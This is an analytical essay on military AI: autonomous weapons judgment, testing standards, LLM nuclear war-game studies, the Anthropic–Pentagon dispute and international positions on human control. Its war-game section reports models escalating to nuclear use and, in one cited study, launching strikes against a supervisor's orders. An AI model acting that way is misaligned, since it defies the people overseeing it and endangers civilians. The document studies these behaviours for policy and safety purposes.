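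DARPA's 2022 call also described the trend towards larger models as unsustainable, but companies kept enlarging their models, and the models kept improving. Alvaro Velasquez, who ran ANSR, still objects to the cost. CU Boulder (2025) quotes him as saying that only big technology companies can now afford to compete. Model size is also a problem for a small drone that has lost its radio link and must run its software on board.

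Dependable explanation is the part of the third wave that language models have not delivered. They readily give reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* that asking for an explanation first generally improved a model's choices, though they acknowledged "clear caveats" about such explanations. The three-wave scheme is therefore out of date on what machines can do with context. DARPA's worry about assurance still stands, because reading a market-day scene correctly a thousand times does not prove that a model will read the next one correctly.

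### Whether contextual judgment can be encoded

Santoro thinks machines can weigh context. He argues that if cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier's judgment, engineers can in principle put them into a model. Some people object that combat is too varied for any model. He answers that a tired soldier would probably also fail in a situation too new for a system trained on extensive data.

Santoro also argues that commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks. In the van example, attacking every van that lingers would hit 160 of the 200 hostile vans and 980 harmless ones. Requiring both cues, if they are independent, would reduce the harmless vans hit to 49 but miss 88 hostile ones. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint is poorly placed to choose between these policies. In his scheme, operators would watch for signs that the whole system is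 failing rather than approve individual attacks.

Ramos disagrees, at least about close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which by inferring intent from behaviour and social cues. Software compares pixels with learned patterns, and in Ramos's words, "AI computes; it does not judge." Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, but wants people to make the decision on the ground, with machines informing it.

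The 2009 firefight is weak support for this position. An experienced leader with elite soldiers and air support made the wrong decision, and Ramos says that AI might have changed the outcome by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions. The account is better evidence about responsibility, since Ramos immediately told the commander whose decision it had been. It is also unclear why a machine's judgment should be worthless just because it is computation. If a machine could tell the playing child from the bomber more often than soldiers did, in places it had never seen, it would matter little whether we called this judgment.

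Santoro's argument has a gap too. A soldier may become suspicious when children suddenly leave the street, without knowing how often that precedes an attack. A language model could also detect the change, but a reliable estimate of 70% requires data on what usually follows, and for rare events those data may not exist. In his reply about novelty, Santoro assumes that someone has to decide immediately. Waiting is often better in an unfamiliar situation, but designers can build that option into a machine only if it can detect that the situation is unfamiliar.

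### Whether proportionality can be computed

Judging proportionality requires estimating civilian harm and military advantage, then comparing the two. Software can already help estimate harm from the size of a blast and the number of people nearby. Military advantage is harder to estimate, because the value of destroying a van depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy does next. There is also no agreed scale for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage.

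*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way for an autonomous weapon to automatically weight each ethical consideration. Its example assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for proportionality and for the protection of its own forces, but obtaining those scores is most of the problem. A calculation on the scores also cannot establish how much a civilian's life ought to count. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, scores how much civilian harm language models tolerate in simulations, but only to compare the models, and says that such decisions rarely have a single right answer.

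A military can make the proportionality rule computable by fixing a maximum number of civilian deaths in advance, as Israeli officers said theirs did in Gaza. A machine could apply such a limit perfectly, but it would not be assessing proportionality, because five civilian deaths may be excessive to kill a junior fighter and acceptable to stop a missile about to hit a city.

Human commanders have no agreed scale either, and the law still expects them to decide, so the lack of one does not show that only people can make the judgment. But without a scale, nobody can mark a machine's answer as simply correct. A test could at most show that the answer falls within the range that reasonable commanders would give. That range is narrow in extreme cases, such as destroying a full school to stop one van. In less extreme cases, it may be so wide that the machine's choice depends on which commanders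 its designers copied.

### Tests that would justify handing over the judgment

Ordinary AI benchmarks would not be enough. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that a coding benchmark can put a price on each solved problem, whereas a military decision has to balance several kinds of risk and success. For a machine that decides about white vans, a convincing set of tests would include at least these:

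- **Unfamiliar places.** The machine works in towns, seasons and traffic it has never seen, against a team that tries to fool it, and loses little accuracy. ANSR's 5% limit is a reasonable starting point.
- **Honest probabilities.** Of the vans it rates at 70%, about 70% turn out to be hostile, in each district separately as well as on average.
- **Linked cues.** Testers feed one false report through several channels, and the machine does not count it several times.
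- **Changed consequences.** Testers keep the van and the evidence the same and move the school. The machine's action changes, but it stays the same when they change only the colour of the houses.
- **Disputed cases.** Experienced commanders and military lawyers judge the same cases without seeing its answers. The machine stays within their range, and holds fire or refers the case to a person when they disagree widely.
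- **A fair comparison with people.** The human side gets the same information, enough time to use it and the option to wait.

The number of trials matters as much as their variety. To be 95% confident that a machine makes a fatal mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 trials without a fatal mistake, and the trials must resemble real use. Simulators can run that many trials. To check whether the trials resemble real use, a military could run the machine alongside real operations for months without giving it any authority, then compare its decisions with what investigators later learned about each van.

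Passing the tests would justify handing over only the kind of decision they covered, and only to the version tested. Giordano (2025), in *Beyond Mechanistic Control*, warns that a system that keeps learning in the field may later behave differently from the version examiners approved. He would first use such systems for intelligence analysis and decision support, where people keep the final authority.

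A military could sensibly let machines decide to hold fire before it lets them decide to attack. To block a strike because a school bus is too close, a machine needs to recognise the bus and measure the distance, but it does not need to judge the value of the strike. Its mistakes would still do harm, since it might block a strike on a hostile vehicle.

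## War games in which language models decide about escalation

At the sixth threshold, machines influence whether a crisis grows into a war. Weapons on both sides might react to each other before anyone has decided to fight, or software might advise the leaders who make that decision. Researchers have mostly studied the advisory role, by having language models play the leaders of rival states. The same model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers in one test and in every run of another, so the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game.

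### How automated weapons could start a fight

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait. Navy A's ships automatically shoot down any drone that comes within five kilometres, and Navy B's coastal batteries automatically fire at any ship that shoots. One of B's drones loses its satellite signal and drifts too close, so a ship shoots it down. A battery then fires at the ship, and A's other ships destroy the battery. Within minutes people have died on both sides, even though every system followed its rules and neither government chose to fight.

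Each rule looks defensive by itself, but neither navy can test its rules against the other's, which are secret. If each response is half as strong as the one before, the exchange dies out, but if each is one and a half times as strong, the sixth response is more than 11 times as strong as the first shot. Either navy could stop the automatic exchange and still keep its automatic defence against drones and missiles by requiring a person to approve any fire at ships or batteries.

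People often compare this danger to a stock-market flash crash. On 6 May 2010 an automated program began selling a very large number of American stock futures. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, and the Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes. It recovered most of that loss within 20 minutes, after an automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

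The comparison with a market crash holds for the cause, since programs that each followed sensible rules produced a result nobody wanted, but not for the recovery. An exchange can pause all its traders at once and cancel trades, but no authority can pause two hostile militaries, and the loss of a ship can't be reversed. Trading programs also interact every day, so engineers can study how they behave together, whereas rival weapons may first interact in a crisis. On the other hand, missiles take minutes to arrive and ammunition runs out, so an exchange of fire would usually develop more slowly than a market crash.

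RAND, an American research organisation, studied the problem in a war game with human players about a conventional conflict. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This is the study most relevant to weapons that select targets, but it was a single game with imagined technology, so it shows how such escalation could happen, not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended assessing whether new systems could cause escalation and studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians. The Patriot shootings of 2003 would be an obvious first case.

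The language-model games are about a second danger, that AI can contribute to a war without controlling any weapon. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up an escalation spiral and overwhelm leaders with information.

### The first games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which a language model ran eight fictional nations. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating trade agreements to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models and scored each action by how escalatory it was.

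All five models escalated at first by a statistically significant amount, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common, and most of the models took violent or nuclear actions only rarely. The design may have encouraged escalation spirals because one model played all eight nations, so every nation shared any aggressive tendency it had. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

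The same summary describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1. In simulations, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. The finding matters for AI agents that can act, but an AI adviser without access to weapons cannot disobey in this way. The models tested are also out of date.

Lamparth and colleagues compared older models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The humans and models still broadly agreed on many choices. Few other studies compare models with humans.

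### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games

The best-known recent games are in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one, for military targets) in 95% of games. Claude did so in 86% of its plays, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

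Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most with the circumstances. It used a tactical weapon in only one of the six games without a deadline, and won none of them. When games had a fixed last turn, it used one in all eight and won six. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly.

The games also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The program told only that model that the change was an accident. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the accident rule turned it into an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 had described one of those actions, a set of strikes, as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne set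 the frequency of accidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often real ones happen. But the games show that an opponent who sees only the action cannot recognise a mistake.

### How far the rules produced the result

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Conceding would therefore normally lose territory. Threats against enemy cities also counted for more once either side had used a tactical weapon. The published rules include military losses but no penalty for civilian deaths.

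The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. The scenarios with deadlines also had some of the most alarming stories, and Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. Still, the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one open-ended scenario, neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns.

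In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a game in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute and models could propose any move. The states avoided war, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson conclude that a model's objective may matter more than its disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed training data full of Cold War strategy, in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026). League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't decide between the explanations. Both could be right, because a model told to win may draw on the strategy in its training data.

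Two other 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2 in different settings. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in which launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians.

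| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | In 1 of 6 plays |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12–20 turns | In 8 of 8 plays |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | In under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Choose the last move against a defenceless enemy | In 100% of runs |

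Some of the difference comes from counting games rather than turns. If a model had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use each turn, it would do so at least once in about 26% of 15-turn games. That is far below the eight out of eight in Payne's deadline games, so the setting mattered too. A headline figure such as 95% describes a model playing a particular game and does not estimate the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

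### Whether the advice is stable

A leader would also need to know whether an AI adviser would give the same advice each time. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Someone who asks only once sees one answer with a rationale and can't tell that the advice varies. A simple precaution would be to ask many times and show the leader all the answers.

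Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use, making up 8–22% of answers, depending on the model. In otherwise identical situations, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. The difference isn't necessarily bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options left out steps such as asking for more information.

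Touchent found that the language a model reasons in can change its decision, even when the strategic situation is the same. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. In a follow-up with English prompts, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and scenario.

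Tests of models from late 2026 are scarce. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal experiment that included Claude Sonnet 5.5. An enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the strike would kill Americans, but it struck in 27 of 32 when the strike would kill Chinese or Iranian civilians. That gap is much too large to be chance, but it comes from one scenario on a personal blog, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it.

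These experiments all test the kind of choice that leaders and their advisers make, not whether a drone can tell a radar from a farm truck or whether a machine can weigh consequences on the battlefield. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that militaries should not use such games to inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. One reason is that a language model often decides both what an actor attempts and what happens next, so a bias can enter twice. Matlin would use the games to look for failures in AI advisers. The games suit this purpose well because finding one dangerous failure is useful even if nobody knows how common it is.

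### Why agreement is widest on nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Britain's defence AI strategy, published that year, added that humans would keep political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any AI used in its strategic systems. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment.

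The usual arguments for relaxing human control are weak for nuclear launches. Having a human approve each attack limits a drone force that makes thousands of them, but a nuclear launch is a single decision, so approval is a small burden. Submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later, so a country that has them does not need to respond at machine speed. A mistake could kill millions of people, and leaders also have a personal interest in keeping this power.

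Countries can also agree more easily because the promise can be narrow. The Biden–Xi statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves each country free to use AI in warning systems, in intelligence and in preparing options. The 2022 promise goes further because it also covers actions that inform the decision, but "involvement" could mean little more than a person reading a machine's summary.

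The United States has since mostly tried to turn the principle into law. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate's June 2026 draft would go further and bar AI from any launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries still have to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country because the technology is arriving before the safeguards.

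The one serious strategic argument for automating a launch is that an enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate, but has less reason to doubt that a machine would if nobody can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way. The threat is more credible because nobody can reconsider, but that would also make a false alarm disastrous. In Payne's games, the opponent backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Those opponents were language models under rules that punished concessions, so this is weak evidence about how governments would react.

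### Whether people would do any better

People also escalate in war games. The American war game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). Models don't always go to extremes. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that nuclear use in simulations usually stays limited, that stalemates and pauses are common, and that exercises among people have led to similar conclusions.

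Nuclear use in a game therefore does not prove that models are more dangerous than people. Payne's games would be much more informative if experienced officials had also played them, under the same scoring and deadlines. Even then, the results might overstate the risk from both models and officials, because games reward players for acting, while real leaders often wait. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that this may partly be luck, but all three models had a worse record in his games.

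Proud Prophet also shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war. A model that plays a disastrous game, by contrast, learns nothing from it unless someone retrains it. And if many governments buy the same model, they all get the same errors, whereas a group of human advisers is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

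The best argument for AI in nuclear command is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If staff need ten minutes to detect and assess it, and software cuts that to five, the leader has 25 minutes to decide instead of 20. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and arrives in ten minutes, the leader has five minutes instead of none.

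The extra time helps only if the warning is right. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) weighs this benefit against the risk of false alarms like the Soviet one in 1983. As an invented example, suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and a real attack comes once in 10,000 days. The actual chance of an attack is presumably far lower. Over 10,000 days there would be about ten false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have a 9% chance of being real. Faster processing would not change that figure, but cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 days would raise it to 50%.

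AI could help most by checking an alarm against independent sensors and looking for reasons to doubt it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a warning system reported an American missile attack in 1983, doubted the alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, which seemed far too few for a real first strike. A system trained on past launches might have missed this clue, because recognizing it requires considering what an attacker would be trying to achieve.

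Leaders might also rely more on warning systems as those systems improve. A government that trusts its system could plan to launch before incoming missiles land, and it would then use the minutes the software saved to prepare the launch. It would gain time for judgment only if it kept forces that could survive an attack, so that the leader could wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

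## Anthropic's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons

In 2026 Anthropic would not let the American military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", and it excluded the company from its supply chain when Anthropic refused. Anthropic argued that present models are too unreliable to work without a person in the loop, though it did not claim that a person must always stay there.

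### From a contract term to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they agreed to terms that were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

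That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then extended the demand to every supplier by requiring an "any lawful use" term in all contracts for AI services. The dispute came to a head within weeks:

- **24 February.** Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
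- **26 February.** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February.** More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
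- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in two courts.

The bombing of Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Claude was still supplying information to American targeting staff.

### What Anthropic objected to

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives different reasons for refusing mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He calls such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that better models would not remove. He objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", though he writes that even these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make these systems more reliable, but he says the Pentagon did not accept.

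His second condition is that fully autonomous weapons have "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", because without oversight nobody can rely on them to show the judgment of trained soldiers. A more accurate model would therefore not be enough. He does not specify the guardrails. If they include a person who can stop each attack, Anthropic would be accepting a human on the loop but still refusing to take people out of the loop.

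Some of the company's other language sounds more absolute. It told the California court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines". A customer could reasonably doubt that good test results would persuade the company to drop the limits, although a company can firmly oppose selling unsafe products and still change its mind when a product becomes safe.

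The scope of the refusal is also uncertain. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop "entirely", but the Pentagon's category also includes weapons that an operator supervises. It is unclear whether Anthropic would let Claude help run a supervised air-defence gun. Just Security warns that imprecise terms like these keep companies from understanding the consequences of their positions.

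The refusal does not cover advisory software, so Anthropic's terms would not have prevented a strike like the one on the school at Minab, where people approved the target.

### Why a reliability condition needs a test

| Position | Effect of better models | What someone must check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent rule that a person approves each attack | None | Whether a person approved |
| Reliability condition | The restriction ends once models are good enough | How often the model errs in the intended use |
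| "Any lawful use" | None on the contract, which already permits the use | Whether the use is lawful |

A permanent rule is easy to check and hard to erode, but it would forbid a weapon even if that weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A reliability condition avoids that problem by allowing such weapons once they are reliable enough. Someone has to define that threshold, however, and Amodei's statement gives no error rate, test or judge. When Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, less than six weeks later, a general could not have used the statement to determine whether it qualified. In October the company still maintained that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare, which may well be true, but the Pentagon cannot meet the standard until someone writes it down.

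A usable condition would specify the task, the operating environment and the highest acceptable rate of attacks on the wrong target. That limit has to reflect how often the military will use the weapon.

The way developers release models makes part of this easier. The California court found that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic replaces it with a newly trained model instead of updating it. A test result therefore holds until the next version is released. The Pentagon and cloud companies already compare each model's answers with baselines and human responses before approving it. A weapons test would also need to include an enemy who tries to fool the model.

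Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is an ideal judge of the models. Anthropic knows their failures best but would earn money if the models passed, while the Pentagon wants the capability and has ranked delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Pentagon's independent test office is better placed to judge, provided it keeps the staff to do the work.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a company's limits may change with its owners or their opinions. A commander also cannot base plans on permission that a supplier might withdraw. Amodei accepts the principle, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

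Michael's best evidence is his account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, the proposal was a bad one, because it would have put an Anthropic employee in the kill chain with authority to refuse but little information about the target. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other part in operational decisions.

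Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in it.

The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to find another supplier, but it does not show that a company must sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, or that the government may punish it for declining. In March the California judge, Rita Lin, noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could switch to a company that allows all lawful uses (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). She treated the question of who should decide which uses are safe as outside the case.

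Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed little about immediate plans. The German broadcaster DW quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". But involvement can mean as little as launching the weapon, and the contract would have left the Pentagon free to change its mind.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, so agreeing to any lawful use leaves most of the decision about autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. The law of war still applies, but no American statute requires a person to approve each attack, and Hegseth can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons himself.

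### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but it dropped the claim after evidence that the company cannot access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

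The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions indefinitely. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a redesign that would stop Claude from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges attributed the exclusion to the rejected contract term rather than to Anthropic's views on regulation.

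That reasoning could extend beyond contract terms to training, where every developer decides what its model will refuse to do. A model trained to refuse to select human targets might also count as manipulated. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required subversion or deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

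On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

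### The vendor clauses of NSPM-11

The administration applied the lesson it drew from this dispute to all suppliers in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the memorandum's two main clauses on suppliers. The first requires agencies to ensure by contract that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* takes this to mean that a company with safety concerns could not withdraw a deployed model without the government's approval.

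The clause would change little for a Claude model already running on classified systems, since Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. It matters more for commercial versions, where the supplier's safeguards can interfere. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody had meant any harm, but the clause is supposed to prevent refusals like that in wartime.

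Under the second clause, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. They may do so "for default", which means the contractor is at fault, or "for convenience", which assigns no fault. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) adds that waivers can last no longer than a year. Crowell & Moring read the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording gives officials plenty of room for interpretation, though one refusal in a negotiation is hardly a repeated pattern.

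The same memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so the government has adopted its own reliability condition. The memorandum also ordered officials to develop standard testing methods within 120 days, and the government, not the supplier, would judge whether a model passes.

### What other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Around the time of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a direct rival, so his word is not enough to judge the deal's terms. A technical safeguard could in principle detect prohibited uses, which Anthropic's contract could not, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. But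 the safeguard would have to recognise when an answer was going to control a weapon.

The Pentagon has also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, The Next Web reports. Since Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, these suppliers presumably accepted "any lawful use". Accepting that term doesn't show that they consider their models reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Companies also don't speak for all their employees. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

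### What one supplier's refusal can achieve

The Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do the work and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about a third of the time. Anthropic had the most leverage while it was the only company approved for classified work, but even then its refusal could only force the Pentagon to spend time and money replacing it. Many autonomous weapons, such as Israel's Harpy, don't need a large language model.

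Anthropic can keep its product out of such weapons only if the customer obeys the contract, and trying to do so is expensive. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a risk other suppliers will have noticed.

The refusal is more valuable as a warning. Amodei's claim concerned the most advanced AI systems in general, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model does not address it. If he is right, the replacement has the same weakness and comes from a company less inclined to disclose it. The Pentagon could publish test results to rebut him if he is wrong.

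A law would bind every supplier and customer, and contracts allowing "any lawful use" would be subject to its limits. The Arms Control Association links this year's bills on military AI to unease in Congress over the administration's policy changes. The duties in the Senate committee's June draft may be close to the guardrails Amodei wants. But a weapon that met those duties could still attack without a person's approval, which is part of what Anthropic refused to let Claude do.

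## British, NATO and United Nations positions on human control

Anthropic could refuse a contract, but only governments can set rules for their own forces or agree on rules with rivals. Britain, its NATO allies and most members of the United Nations say that people must remain responsible for attacks, but none of the standards they have proposed clearly requires a person to approve each attack. In May 2026 a British minister argued that the military must be able to take the human out of the loop, and in November a UN conference failed to open negotiations on a treaty that could have limited this.

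### What the three wordings would forbid

British policy, set out in the 2022 Ministry of Defence paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the ministry's internal rulebook on AI, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states asked for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

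Two uses of the same drone show how far these standards differ. In both, nobody can contact the drone after launch.

| Standard | A commander studies an empty area, then sends the drone to find one type of radar there for 20 minutes | A commander sends the drone to hunt soldiers in a town for six hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain: context-appropriate involvement | Allowed | Probably forbidden, but the ministry decides what suits the context |
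| NATO: appropriate judgment and care | Allowed | Doubtful, though naming a responsible commander would meet part of the standard |
| 42 states: meaningful human control | Allowed if strict limits count as control, forbidden if someone must be able to intervene | Forbidden |

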